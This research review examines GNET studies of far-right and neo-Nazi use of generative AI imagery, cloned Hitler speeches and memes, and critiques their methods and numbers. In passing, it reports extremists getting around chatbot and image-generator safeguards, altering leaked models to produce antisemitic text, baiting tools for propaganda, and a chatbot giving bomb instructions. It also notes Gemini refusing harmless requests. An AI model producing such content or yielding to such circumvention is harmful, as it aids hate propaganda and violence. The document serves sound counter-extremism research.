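# GNET analyses of far-right and neo-Nazi use of AI-generated images and memes

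## What GNET is and what it forecast in 2023

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) is an academic research initiative at King's College London that studies how violent extremists use technology. It publishes short articles called Insights. Since February 2023, several have covered far-right and neo-Nazi users who make propaganda, racist memes and idealised imagery with generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request). The earliest is a forecast based on sample propaganda that its authors generated themselves. For later Insights, authors read extremist channels and threads, counted posts or measured views.

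Three terms recur throughout this report. Far-right accelerationism is the belief that violence should hasten social collapse so that a white-ruled order can follow. The Great Replacement is a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through migration. The man who killed 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 named his manifesto after it. A meme is an image or format that users copy, alter and share, often as a joke. Memes can reach people who would never read a manifesto, and those who share them can deny that they meant what the memes say.

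### The network and its Insights

GNET is the academic arm of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that works to keep terrorists from exploiting digital platforms. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter founded GIFCT in June 2017, largely in response to Islamic State's use of social media. It became an independent non-profit in 2020 and now has more than 35 member companies, according to *Fighting Terror with Tech* by Fink and Saltman (2025), two of its senior staff. Member contributions fund its operations (GIFCT, 2022). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of seven companies to join in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

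The Centre for Statecraft and National Security, in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, now hosts GNET, according to GNET's *What We Do*. GNET's *Partners* still names the former host, the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, in the same department. GNET's descriptions of itself give no founding date, but two member institutions have pages titled *Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET)* that do. The page from George Washington University's Program on Extremism dates the formal launch to June 2020, and the one from PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, dates the start of GNET's work to that summer. Fink and Saltman mention that GIFCT had an academic wing by the end of 2017, presumably a predecessor of GNET.

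Partner institutions receive no technology-company money through GNET, except to cover the cost of events they host on its behalf. Authors receive £300 per Insight under the terms in GNET's *Write for Us*. Each Insight is 1,500 to 2,000 words on a current topic involving violent extremism and technology. GNET asks for analysis of groups, individuals, movements or trends, along with solutions or practical recommendations for technology companies. It does not accept opinion pieces and forbids the use of AI in the written portions.

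GIFCT (2022) told its members that the Insights were short posts relevant to their day-to-day work, and counted 400 so far, by 230 contributors. The posts vary widely in topic, and GNET's list for November 2026 includes pieces on neo-Nazi ideology in Russia, jihadist-themed humour on Indonesian TikTok and the Houthis' use of an AI coding tool. GIFCT (2025) drew on GNET's work for a policy brief on how terrorists and other violent groups exploit AI.

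An Insight author with 2,000 words and an audience of content moderators has little room for method, and a finding that extremists tried a tool and lost interest would fit the format less well than a new threat. GNET's members also pledge to surround primary material with analysis and to avoid reproducing it in ways that spread it, which is sensible but leaves readers less evidence to check. GNET (2021), a survey report on technology and violent extremism, states that its conclusions are the authors' own and do not represent GIFCT, GNET or the host centre. Insights are also signed, so it makes sense to read them the same way.

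### How image generators work, and who can police them

Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 are diffusion models. To build one, a developer collects a very large number of captioned pictures and adds random noise to them, from a little to so much that only static remains. The noisy picture is x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. The developer trains a neural network to estimate ε from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this, typically for a few dozen steps. Another network turns the user's description into numbers that steer each estimate, so the static gradually becomes a picture that fits the description. The program does not look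 up an existing picture and paste from it. The same description gives a different result when the starting static is different.

This last property is a problem for GIFCT's best-known tool, a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos that members have already identified as terrorist content. Platforms use the hashes to recognise copies. Fink and Saltman report that within 48 hours of the Christchurch attack, the database held more than 800 visually distinct variants of the attacker's video. Those variants all came from one recording, but an image generator can produce 800 pictures with no common original, and the hash of one is little help in recognising the others.

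Enforcement therefore depends more on the point where users make the pictures, and the options there depend largely on where the model runs. Midjourney is a hosted service, so the model stays on the company's computers, and users send in a description and receive a picture. The company can refuse a request, inspect the result, keep a record, close the account, or tighten a rule for every user at once. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, and run the model on a home computer with a good graphics card. The developer does not see the requests, has no account to close, and cannot recall files that people have already copied. Users can also train their copies further on pictures they choose.

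The nearest documented case in GNET's early work concerns a language model. Daniel Siegel's *‘RedPilled AI’* (2023) traces the leak of LLaMA, which Meta had released on 24 February 2023 to people it approved. A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within two weeks of the leak, users there had made altered versions that produced antisemitic text. Meta asked for the link to be removed, but customised models kept circulating. Siegel worked from screenshots and could not tell how the altered models had been trained or changed, so the case is better evidence of how quickly users altered LLaMA and how Meta lost control of it than of what the users had built.

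Siegel (2024) noted in *AI Jihad*, a later article mostly about jihadists, that some users run open-source models stripped of safety features, while others get around the safeguards of DALL-E, OpenAI's hosted image generator. OpenAI can close a gap in its safeguards once it learns of it, but no one can do that for a model on someone else's computer.

### The February 2023 forecast

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Siegel, 2023), the earliest of the Insights, appeared on 17 February 2023, eleven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Siegel made the forecast with Mary Bennett, an analyst at the research non-profit More in Common, whom GNET's author archive lists as Mary Bennett Doty.

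Siegel and Bennett noted that extremist groups had moved on from videos and magazines to material that audiences could play or share, a trend older than generative AI. Neo-Nazis had made first-person shooting games, and other groups had modified versions of Super Mario and Doom. Islamic State supporters had posted clips with battle hymns on TikTok. In 2022, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, had identified 40 white supremacist artists on Spotify, some with meme-like album covers. Siegel and Bennett argued that conventional propaganda needs trained people to plan, make and distribute it, and that generative AI might let a wide variety of groups produce more propaganda, and more sophisticated propaganda, with much less effort.

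To support the prediction, they generated samples with AI tools. They used ChatGPT to write video-game storylines on Islamic State and far-right themes, code for changing a game's graphics, scripts for an imaginary Syrian militia and a song for skinhead hate groups. They made 3D objects with Scenario, a tool for game artists. Images were a small part of the exercise. They used Midjourney to create an image for an imaginary video game about the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, and a cover for an imaginary punk skinhead album.

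Neither picture is plainly forbidden. A news illustrator might want a picture of the Capitol riot, and not all skinheads are racists. Such an image becomes propaganda largely through the game or song it promotes, which the image generator has no access to. But Midjourney and ChatGPT both returned an error message for requests that directly concerned Nazis, which Siegel and Bennett took as a sign that the safeguards were working.

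Siegel and Bennett did not expect the safeguards to be enough. They warned that some users were already altering the datasets behind generative models to get harmful content that the tools would otherwise ban. They called the results "mischief models" and predicted that these would improve as the technology did. The warning applies best to models whose files users can obtain, since outsiders cannot retrain Midjourney. The two Midjourney pictures came from a hosted service, and Siegel and Bennett showed no output from a mischief model, so their samples did not test the danger they stressed most. Their remedies were also mostly for companies that control their own products. They proposed larger trust and safety teams to think through the worst uses of each feature, and software that detects AI-made content, which platforms might one day build in.

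Samples like these show only that a certain tool, on a certain day, would produce roughly the album cover a user asked for. That was useful to know in early 2023, when few moderators had much experience with these tools, and the refusals were useful in the same way. But Siegel and Bennett did not report how many requests they made or how often the tools refused, so there is no rate to compare with later tests. The people writing the prompts were also not extremists. Their results could overstate what a propagandist would produce, because a researcher may take more care over a picture, or understate it, because a committed user may keep trying long after a researcher has stopped.

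The prediction about quantity is the better supported half of the forecast. People usually make more of something when it becomes much easier to make, and image generators remove almost all the work of making a still image. A picture from Midjourney is ready to post, while a game storyline from ChatGPT leaves nearly all the work of making the game undone. So the argument is stronger for images than for games, which Siegel and Bennett treated first and at greatest length. They acknowledged that the tools available then could not generate entire videos, which newer tools can do.

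Early in the article, Siegel and Bennett wrote that generative AI "may enable and accelerate" the production of propaganda. By the end, they called the tools "much more effective for radicalisation, recruitment, and retention" than the propaganda of the past. They reported no measure of effectiveness, such as a test audience or a comparison between the generated album cover and one by a human designer. For the stronger claim to hold, extremists would have to take up the tools, the output would have to get past moderators and reach people, and it would have to change some of those people's minds or behaviour more often than older material did. The article's background gives some reason for doubt. People made the games and the music on Spotify without these tools, and some of the bands already had thousands of followers, so a generated album cover may not add much.

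Miron Lakomy used a similar but more systematic method in an experiment with chatbots and free image generators from March to May 2023, summarised for GNET in *Artificial Intelligence as a Terrorism Enabler?* (2023). The experiment dealt mainly with Islamic State and al-Qaeda and covered the far right only briefly. Lakomy found that the image generators were of limited use to terrorists at that time, partly because they blocked violent scenes and partly because the pictures had visible flaws, but added that this might soon change.

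Lakomy's verdict is more modest than Siegel and Bennett's, but it does not settle the question for the far right, because Lakomy was judging the tools against the most graphic kinds of terrorist propaganda. A racist meme or a flattering picture of a white family needs no combat footage. Lakomy also suggested that companies make generated content public and require a payment card at registration, so that terrorist media workers would risk their anonymity, but neither measure would affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

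Evidence of actual use emerged slowly, and observers interpreted it differently. Thirteen months after the forecast, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (Wells, 2024), published by the Middle East Institute, reported relatively few signs that terrorists and violent extremists were exploiting generative AI. It cited a November 2023 report by Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, which described their use of it as being in an "experimental phase". However, a February 2024 GNET Insight on Telegram accelerationists had described generative AI as one of the most popular ways of making far-right propaganda (GNET, 2024). The two accounts may be compatible, since Wells was considering terrorism in general and the Insight covered a loose collective in which individuals act on their own. Neither gave figures for this activity, and in January 2025 *AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025) reported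 that little was still known about the scale or popularity of particular tactics.

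## What researchers saw in Telegram channels, 4chan threads and TikTok videos

Most GNET Insights on this subject describe what their authors found by reading extremist channels or threads. This method works well for showing what the pictures look like, which older propaganda they copy, and what the people who post them say they want. It is a poor way to estimate how common the pictures are, because researchers tend to pick channels they find interesting. It also cannot establish how a picture affects its viewers, most of whom leave no comment. The authors rate the threat quite differently, partly because they studied different parts of the far right.

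### British groups and their suspicion of AI

*Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of AI and Alt-Tech* (Allchorn, 2023) examined the Telegram channels of three non-violent British groups (Patriotic Alternative, Britain First and Identity England) and of Tommy Robinson, former leader of the English Defence League, an anti-Islam street movement. The channels had mentioned AI since 2021, but only in a fraction of their posts, and nearly all of these were hostile to AI. Identity England shared conspiracy theories about the World Economic Forum, and other posts presented AI as a tool for global control or the elimination of humanity. Only two posts tied AI to the groups' core hostility to immigrants and Jews. The one favourable post invited members of Patriotic Alternative to generate AI images for a competition, as a community activity.

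Allchorn concluded that far-right use of AI was "still in its infancy". The evidence supports this for these four channels, but Allchorn did not give the number of posts examined. The analysis also focused on how the groups discussed AI, so it may have missed AI images they posted without mentioning where the images came from.

A month later Tech Against Terrorism published the briefing from which Wells quoted the phrase "experimental phase", and it included a channel devoted to AI-generated pro-Nazi images. The two findings are compatible because Tech Against Terrorism looks for terrorist and violent extremist material, while Allchorn had chosen groups that avoid violence. One of them, Britain First, is a political party that had long used posts about the Royal Family and the army to attract non-aligned users. In an undated statement, Tech Against Terrorism says it has archived more than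 20,000 AI-made items, without giving a far-right share, but acknowledges that extremists' experiments may still be in their infancy.

In Britain, at least, far-right use of generative AI is no longer in its infancy. VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, reports that Grok, the AI model built into X, has become popular among the British extreme right, partly because it became free to UK users in December 2024. In January 2026 a purple-haired goth schoolgirl called Amelia became a far-right heroine. She came from Pathways, a game for secondary schools that the UK interior ministry had funded to warn pupils against extremism. AI-generated videos of her circulated around Europe and the United States, according to The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation,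 found in *Amelia, the AI-generated character co-opted and monetised online* (2026) that people were also making money from her, partly through an Amelia-themed cryptocurrency.

### Accelerationist channels on Telegram

*Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination* (Borgonovo, 2024, with Silvano Rizieri Lucini and Giulia Porrino) claims that generative AI had become one of the most popular ways of making far-right propaganda. They studied a loose accelerationist collective on Telegram, most of whose channels are neo-Nazi and distribute instructions for terrorist attacks. Its members have no public reputation to protect, and they cite the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, to justify using every available technology against "the system". Citing him is odd, since he wanted to destroy industrial technology, but this justification helps explain why they took to AI while the British groups were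 denouncing it.

Some of the collective's channels do little except make and share AI images. Two of these had posted nearly 8,000 photos in total. Borgonovo, Lucini and Porrino sorted the material into three categories.

Pictures in the first category glorify Nazi Germany's soldiers and other military figures. The authors argue that these reinforce an ideal of the strong, white, militant man and persuade viewers that violence is necessary and beautiful. One example shows a man in tactical gear and a skull mask, captioned with the opening line of Kaczynski's manifesto. The caption uses a typeface from the propaganda of Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi terrorist group. Someone familiar with the subculture would recognise the lettering, which a newcomer might miss.

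The second category is racist and antisemitic imagery. Some images blame Jews for the COVID-19 pandemic. Others condense the Great Replacement conspiracy theory into a single picture by blaming Jews for the arrival of migrants in Europe. Some also carry acronyms that call for killing Black people or Jews.

The third category is memes, described in the analysis as a simple and effective way to spread propaganda. The most common characters were Pepe the Frog and Moon Man. Pepe began in a harmless comic in 2005, was popular on 4chan by 2008, and began to attract a white supremacist following in 2014. Moon Man started out in 1986 as Mac Tonight, a McDonald's mascot, and the far right adopted him in 2015. In the AI versions, Pepe resembles Hitler and Moon Man attacks a Black man.

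This is the strongest evidence in the early Insights that neo-Nazis were using image generators in earnest, beyond a competition or a few experiments. However, the figure of 8,000 covers everything the two channels had posted as photos, which may include reposts and pictures not made by AI. The Insight also doesn't report how many images fell into each category, or what share of propaganda in the wider collective came from AI, so "one of the most popular" methods is an impression. Its claim that the militant images are effective at radicalising people is inferred from the pictures and the ideology behind them, without evidence from viewers.

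They do not identify the image generators either, so it is unclear whether the pictures came from hosted services or downloaded models. They urge technology companies to watch for models that extremists own and to set up threat assessment teams, but it is hard to tell which companies should act without knowing which tools were used. Their most serious concerns are about future cybercrime and more targeted propaganda, or about language models. One eco-fascist channel had asked language models about bomb components.

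### The Gemini thread on 4chan

Bowes (2024), in *‘It’s Over! White People are Finished’*, analysed a 4chan thread about Gemini, Google's chatbot. On 21 February 2024 a writer for the Babylon Bee, a right-wing American satire site, posted a screenshot on X of a failed attempt to get a picture of a white man from Gemini. The request was for a picture of a pope, and the two results were a South Asian woman and a Black man. Someone copied the screenshot to /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, with the caption that white people were finished, and other users replied with their own attempts. One had asked for pictures of a Swedish couple, and two of the four results showed interracial couples. Another had asked for eighth-century Catholic clergy, and two of the four results showed non-white men or women.

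Gemini really was faulty. On 23 February, about three weeks after Google launched the image feature, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of football players may want to see one. But the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not show a range, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the offence and bias in some responses were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

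The users on /pol/ were pointing to a real error, but they added a motive, claiming that Jews and a global elite had built AI to help get rid of white people. Dean, writing for GNET a year later, called the underlying tactic baiting, which means prompting an AI tool to give an answer that can be shown as proof of anti-white or liberal bias. Allchorn's sample included a similar example that Robinson had circulated, a screenshot of a user trying to trick ChatGPT into a dispute about pregnancy and gender. Filters against hateful pictures do little about baiting, because the picture can be harmless, such as a portrait of a pope.

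The subtitle of Bowes's Insight refers to "Accelerationist Memes using Generative AI", but none of its four illustrations, as Bowes describes them, is both AI-made and a call for collapse. One is the screenshot of Gemini's popes. Another is an antisemitic cartoon that accompanied a call for pogroms, and a third is a common meme template in which social collapse stops "globalists" from gaining total control. Bowes treats the cartoon and the template as accelerationist but does not say that AI made either. The fourth is the only one Bowes describes as an AI image made to demean people. It shows a Jewish man on a ship full of Black migrants, and Bowes connects it with the Great Replacement.

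The user who posted the ship image wrote that Jews would corrupt AI one way or another and that open-source AI was therefore necessary. This may be the most useful detail in the thread, because it shows a user turning a fault in a hosted product into an argument for models that no company can supervise. But one thread and one hostile picture are not enough to support Bowes's description of generative AI as "a valuable weapon for information warfare."

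There is better evidence of organised image-making on the same board. In *Propaganda for Fun*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) traced it to about September 2023, when 4chan users began threads encouraging one another to make AI propaganda. The threads included guides and typically drew dozens of new images each. For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected about 900 images from April to July 2024, used a detector to pick out the AI-made ones, and ended up with 66. They judged 19 of these racist, 19 antisemitic and 6 Nazi-related. Since an image could count under several headings, at least 28 of the 66 were neither racist nor antisemitic. Only about 100 of the 900 images came directly from 4chan threads. The other 800 or more came from an X account that reposted 4chan material, so they reflected its owner's taste.

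### Old styles and new tools

Very little in these pictures is new. Fashwave, the neon style of the German soldiers in one of Borgonovo's examples, dates from the mid-2010s. *Understanding Fashwave* (Macnair, 2023) describes how the American alt-right took over vaporwave, a retro-looking genre of electronic music, and added swastikas, fascist speeches, Greco-Roman statues and photographs of "traditional" white families. The music faded after YouTube and Spotify cracked down on it, but the look survived in newer memes, including some that support Donald Trump.

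Terrorwave, the style behind the man in the skull mask, is slightly newer, having emerged on 4chan around 2018, according to Molloy's *Terrorwave* (2023). Its makers took photographs of masked fighters from Northern Ireland, Chechnya or the Balkans and edited them to look like worn videotape. They cared more about how the fighters looked than what they were fighting for, so they could turn a picture of an Irish republican gunman into neo-Nazi propaganda by adding a symbol or slogan. Many of these images carry no extremist logo, so they spread easily on mainstream platforms.

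Molloy also offers some evidence that style matters to attackers. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 wrote in his manifesto that he had chosen his tactical gloves for their appearance. The attack took place three months before Stable Diffusion was released. If glamorous images of violence help inspire attackers, such images were already available without AI, and the question is whether a larger supply makes matters worse.

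According to the ADL, AI has changed how these images are made: they take far less time, users around the world can contribute them, and they require hardly any artistic training. Many of the tools are also free. A terrorwave artist had to find a suitable photograph and know how to edit it, but anyone with an image generator can produce a picture of an invented masked fighter.

In *Francoism Online*, Mrozowska (2026) found the same mixture of old and new in Spain, in posts that glorify Francisco Franco, dictator until 1975. AI videos show Franco dancing, or famous singers performing the anthem of the Spanish fascist party. These and a Francoist version of Pepe appear alongside ordinary memes, old recordings and merchandise. Mrozowska also found the anthem in 8,459 TikTok videos, but that figure is not a count of AI-generated content.

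Hidden symbols are a possible exception. Some image generators let a user supply a shape with the written description, and build the scene around that shape. It is easiest to see from a distance or when the picture is small. The ADL found a Nazi skull emblem hidden in a picture of a winter cabin, and calls for violence hidden in scenes of family life. On 20 April 2024, Hitler's birthday, the Michigan chapter of a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range with an image of Hitler in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to get past its filters.

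Artists have hidden faces in landscapes for centuries, but few propagandists could have painted such a picture, and almost none could have made hundreds. AI has given extremists a kind of image they could not easily get before, whereas they could already make pictures of Pepe without it. These hidden messages are also hard for automated moderation to detect. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, found that the best of six moderation classifiers caught no more than about a quarter of such images, although human annotators noticed the hidden message at once in about two thirds of them.

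### Cloned voices and cartoon vegetables

By late 2025 the Insights covered video as well as still images. In one, Daria Alexe examined videos in which Hitler appears to give his speeches in English. Since January 2024, neo-Nazi users had been uploading short archive recordings to commercial voice-cloning services, most notably ElevenLabs, which produced English versions with the rhythm and tone of his voice. The users added popular music and left out swastikas to avoid moderation. One TikTok video showed only a silhouette of Hitler and a caption hinting that the real villain had been someone else.

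ElevenLabs controls its model through a hosted service, but it acknowledged misuse within days of opening a test version in January 2023. It introduced consent checks and account monitoring, but according to Alexe these did not stop the abuse.

This form is arguably new. An actor could have read the speeches in English, but not in Hitler's own voice, which seems to be much of the attraction. Some commenters treat the videos as a revelation and claim that the authorities had kept the speeches untranslated to hide the truth, although English translations have been in print since the 1940s.

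Alexe calls the videos "powerful tools of ideological normalisation and emotional radicalisation" and cites ISD for the claim that they had over fifty million views. This misreads the source. The fifty million figure in ISD's *Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism* (2024) covers all the posts analysts found glorifying Hitler, questioning the facts about his intentions or including his speeches in English. Seven AI-generated speech videos on YouTube accounted for 6.9 million views, and one post on X for another 7.9 million. These audiences are still large, but the evidence of radicalisation is weaker because it consists mainly of admiring comments, which people who already admire Hitler are more likely to leave.

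In the most recent of these Insights, it is no longer clear that the people making the material are extremists. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, which Pugnana (2026) wrote with Grazia Ludovica Giardini and Eleonora Ristuccia, was the latest title on far-right AI imagery that GNET had listed by 3 December 2026. It is about AI slop, cheap and mass-produced AI content made mainly to attract views. Melodramas about cartoon fruit and vegetables had become popular on TikTok, and gory versions followed. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. The bright, childlike animation may help the videos get past TikTok's ban on extreme violence. Some imitate Mexican cartels or Islamic State propaganda, and others borrow from the extreme right.

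The far-right evidence comes largely from one account. Its profile referred to Atomwaffen Division and to No Lives Matter, an online subculture that celebrates violence for its own sake. The account had posted a vegetable version of an Atomwaffen recruitment picture, and commenters joked about potato supremacy and mentioned the death tolls of far-right attacks. The paper refers to a "significant number" of users who share slop in extremist or cartel styles, but gives neither the number nor the sample size.

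Even so, Giardini, Pugnana and Ristuccia believe that the makers of this material were imitating an aesthetic, and that committed supporters of the organised extremist scenes did not directly produce it. They do not explain how they know, and the Atomwaffen account looks like a doubtful case. If they are right, a Nazi reference in an AI video may reflect conviction, a taste for shock or simply a wish for views, and the video alone will often not be enough to tell which. They still rate the danger as serious. They fear that the videos make cruelty seem funny and that curious teenagers will follow the comments, where users explain which platforms the original material came from, to real extremist propaganda. The comments make that route plausible, but the researchers do not identify anyone who took it.

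## A count of 850 white supremacist Telegram posts about generative AI

Louis Dean, a junior analyst at the consultancy Crest Advisory, studied which uses of generative AI were most popular among white supremacists on Telegram and what they thought of the technology. Other researchers had mostly described this activity without counting it. The results appeared in two Insights, one in January 2025 on use and one in February on discussion. Making images was the most common use, but complaints about AI were even more common.

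### How Dean built the dataset

Dean used Telegram's channel search to find public channels that promoted white supremacy, starting with the words "white" and "Nazi". Dean then searched each channel for AI terms to confirm that it contained posts about generative AI, and repeated the process until there were 38 channels. Dean calls this snowball sampling, a method in which early finds lead to later ones.

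A scraping tool called Telepathy then copied everything the channels had posted from 1 January 2018 to 15 April 2024. A search for words such as "ChatGPT" found 650 relevant posts. AI images are often posted without such words, so Dean also checked posts containing only images, video or audio and added those that seemed relevant, bringing the total to 850.

In the last stage, Dean used thematic content analysis, sorting the posts into themes and counting how often each theme occurred. Some themes came from earlier research and others from the posts themselves. A single post could count under several themes, so the 850 posts produced 1,077 "instances" of engagement with AI. The percentages below are shares of those 1,077 instances.

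| Type of engagement | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical use** | **447** | **42%** |
| Propaganda, all forms | 347 | 32% |
| – generated images | 222 | 21% |
| – manipulation (baiting and tricking) | 68 | 6% |
| – audio or video | 44 | 4% |
| Disinformation | 34 | 3% |
| **Discussion** | **630** | **58%** |
| Pessimism about AI | 375 | 35% |
| Knowledge sharing | 121 | 11% |
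| Optimism about AI | 91 | 8% |
| News about AI | 43 | 4% |

The table leaves out 13 other instances of propaganda and 66 that were either experiments with no clear purpose or advice on violence.

### Images, songs and fakes

Generated images made up half of all tactical use. The more common of the two main types was the hate meme, which puts racist or antisemitic imagery into a joke format. Many reused old jokes. Dean's examples are AI versions of Pepe the Frog and of a long-established caricature of a Jewish merchant. The other type flatters the people who share it, mostly by idolising mythical "Aryan" warriors or soldiers of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. A separate study by Borgonovo, Lucini and Porrino had described much the same mixture a year earlier.

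Audio and video accounted for only 44 instances, mostly translations and restorations of Hitler's speeches, including the 1939 speech in which he threatened the annihilation of the Jews. Others were songs, such as a cowboy ballad in a clone of Hitler's voice. Dean says this material emerged in 2024, and the data end in mid-April of that year. If most of the 44 instances date from those few months, the category was growing quickly despite its small total.

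The disinformation was mainly lifelike pictures meant to compromise someone, including one of a famous actress as a Nazi. Quality varied a lot, although the 2024 attempts were much better than those from January 2023. Dean attributes the low count to the tools, which at the time still had trouble with details such as hands. The count may also be low because the best fakes are the hardest for a researcher to recognise, and so to count.

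Advice on violence was the rarest use. Dean describes one case in which a chatbot gave instructions for building a bomb, and is concerned that the conversation was in an open channel where thousands of people could have seen it.

### Baiting and tricking

In 68 instances, users manipulated an AI tool to get an answer they could display. Baiting, as in the Gemini episode, makes the tool look like an enemy, while tricking makes it look like a reluctant ally because its answer seems to support white supremacist ideas such as racial segregation.

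In one of Dean's examples of baiting, a user asked Microsoft Bing's image generator for a picture of a Viking family, and it produced a Black family. The picture appeared on a white supremacist channel, where it fed claims about the Great Replacement.

Posts like this often include the exact wording of the request. The wording is part of the propaganda, because without it nobody could tell whether the user had asked for a Black family. It also lets readers try the same request, adjust it and post the result. Dean describes this as a way of crowdsourcing the best prompts, and reports that baiting posts often received hundreds or even thousands of interactions. Unlike with an ordinary meme, a reader can repeat the request, and getting a similar picture seems to confirm the claim. The reader doesn't see how many attempts produced an unremarkable white family, because nobody bothered to post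 those.

Advice on propaganda images made up 41% of all knowledge sharing, and the most common kind was prompts for baiting image generators. Another 46 instances dealt with getting around the safety restrictions of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Because of this double purpose, a baiting post that includes its prompt counts twice, as tactical use and as knowledge sharing, which Dean classes as discussion. But sharing a working prompt is closer to using AI than to having an opinion about it. If the 121 instances of knowledge sharing were counted as use instead, use would lead discussion by 568 to 509. The finding that these channels talked about AI more than they used it therefore depends on classing knowledge sharing as discussion.

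### Why they use what they denounce

Pessimism was the largest category of discussion, with 375 instances across 32 of the 38 channels. More than half of these (199) presented AI as a threat to humanity, most often as a tool of surveillance and totalitarian control. Another 114 presented it as a threat to white people or to the white supremacist movement, and 62 claimed that a secret group, such as globalists or Jews, controlled AI. Posters in the British channels Allchorn studied had rarely tied AI to their main hatreds, but the connection was common in Dean's later and more extreme sample.

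Optimism was much rarer, with 91 instances. Of these, 78 presented AI as good for white people or their movement, typically by celebrating news that a mainstream chatbot had said something racist. Dean sees a "concerning shift" here, but gives no monthly or yearly figures to show it.

The same movement uses AI with some enthusiasm and calls it a menace. Dean explains this apparent contradiction by saying that white supremacists distrust AI in the hands of governments and large technology companies but make an exception for their own purposes. This is plausible, but part of the contradiction may also come from adding the channels together. Dean does not report how many of the 32 pessimistic channels also posted AI propaganda, so some of the people denouncing AI may not be the ones using it. Baiting involves no contradiction, because the user generates the picture in order to denounce the tool.

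### How far the numbers can be trusted

Generated images account for 222 of the 1,077 instances, or about 21%, compared with 35% for pessimism. Dean concludes that generated images are "overwhelmingly" the most frequent tactical use, which is true in this dataset. This does not mean that images dominate white supremacists' engagement with AI, let alone their propaganda.

The study cannot show how common AI images are among white supremacists, because it only included channels with posts about AI. Dean also does not report how many posts the 38 channels made in total, so the share that the 850 represent is unknown. For a different study, published by GNET in October 2024, researchers started with nearly 2.8 million images from extremist Telegram channels and drew 25,000 at random from each of ten ideological groups. Checking a sample like that for AI images would give an estimate of how common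 they are.

A coder identifying AI images by eye may mistake a digital painting for one, or miss a generated picture that looks like a photograph. The keyword search caught posts that mentioned AI, and the manual review covered posts with no text, so both would apparently have missed an AI picture with an ordinary caption. Complaints about AI are much easier to find because they nearly always mention it, so the count probably understates images relative to discussion.

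Dean reports no test of agreement between coders, in which two people sort the same posts separately and compare their results. Such a test matters most where categories overlap. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot's answer might be baiting, a complaint about liberal bias, or both. Without the test, differences of a few instances between the smaller categories mean little. The gap between 222 images and 34 items of disinformation is probably too wide for coding errors alone to explain.

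Dean's total of 222 is far below the nearly 8,000 photos that Borgonovo and colleagues found in two dedicated channels. The larger figure covers every photo in those channels, while Dean counted only recognised AI propaganda in channels that mostly did other things, an average of about six instances per channel. Timing does not explain the difference, because Borgonovo and colleagues published their article in February 2024, before Dean's data end. Either Dean's searches missed the specialist channels or the procedure missed most of their pictures. The figures suggest that a few channels produce AI images in bulk and many others post one occasionally, in which case a total depends heavily on whether the sample includes a specialist channel.

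Dean also wrote that image generators had let white supremacists make "more effective, appealing and tailored" radicalising content, with less time and labour. The savings are plausible, but the study did not measure effectiveness. Its closest evidence is the interactions on baiting posts, which it did not compare with those on similar posts made without AI. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, expected generative AI to give a lone propagandist the abilities of a graphic designer, but warned in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that "reams of spam-like propaganda may prove a turn-off."

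### Dean's recommendations and what Britain did

Dean gives no formal threat rating but uses strong language. In the first Insight, Dean considers it highly likely that worse advice on violence is circulating in private channels, and ends by referring to terrorist threats that AI is "almost certainly likely to facilitate". The study did not look at private channels, and its evidence on attack planning is the bomb conversation. The data much more strongly support the narrower concern that making racist pictures had become a routine use of AI in these circles.

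Most of the recommendations follow from that concern. Dean wants the makers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to invest more in preventing extremist propaganda, and providers of open-source image tools to audit whether anyone is training their models to produce it. Dean also wants Suno, a music generator, to have stronger safeguards and clearer rules on extremism. Such an audit is realistic for altered models that users share on a website, but not for copies they keep on their own computers.

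Dean thinks the UK government should bring in the law against extremist use of AI that the Labour Party had promised, amend the Online Safety Act where necessary, and make sure that terrorism law covers AI tools. The promise was probably the one reported in BBC News' *Labour outlines law to ban training AI chatbot to spread terror*. In July 2023, a year before Labour took office, its home affairs spokeswoman, Yvette Cooper, said the party would make it a crime to purposefully train chatbots to "spout terrorist material". Even if kept in full, the pledge would have done little about the images in Dean's count, since it concerned chatbots and terrorism.

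Hall recommended in July 2025 that the government consider a different offence, based on racial hatred. In remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, Hall argued that it would be very hard to prove someone had designed a model specifically to produce terrorist content, so it would be better to ban making a program specifically designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. Such a law might cover a model trained on racist memes, but it would not cover a general tool like Midjourney. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, the home secretary, Mahmood (2025), agreed to include the recommendation in work on wider AI legislation that the department was already considering.

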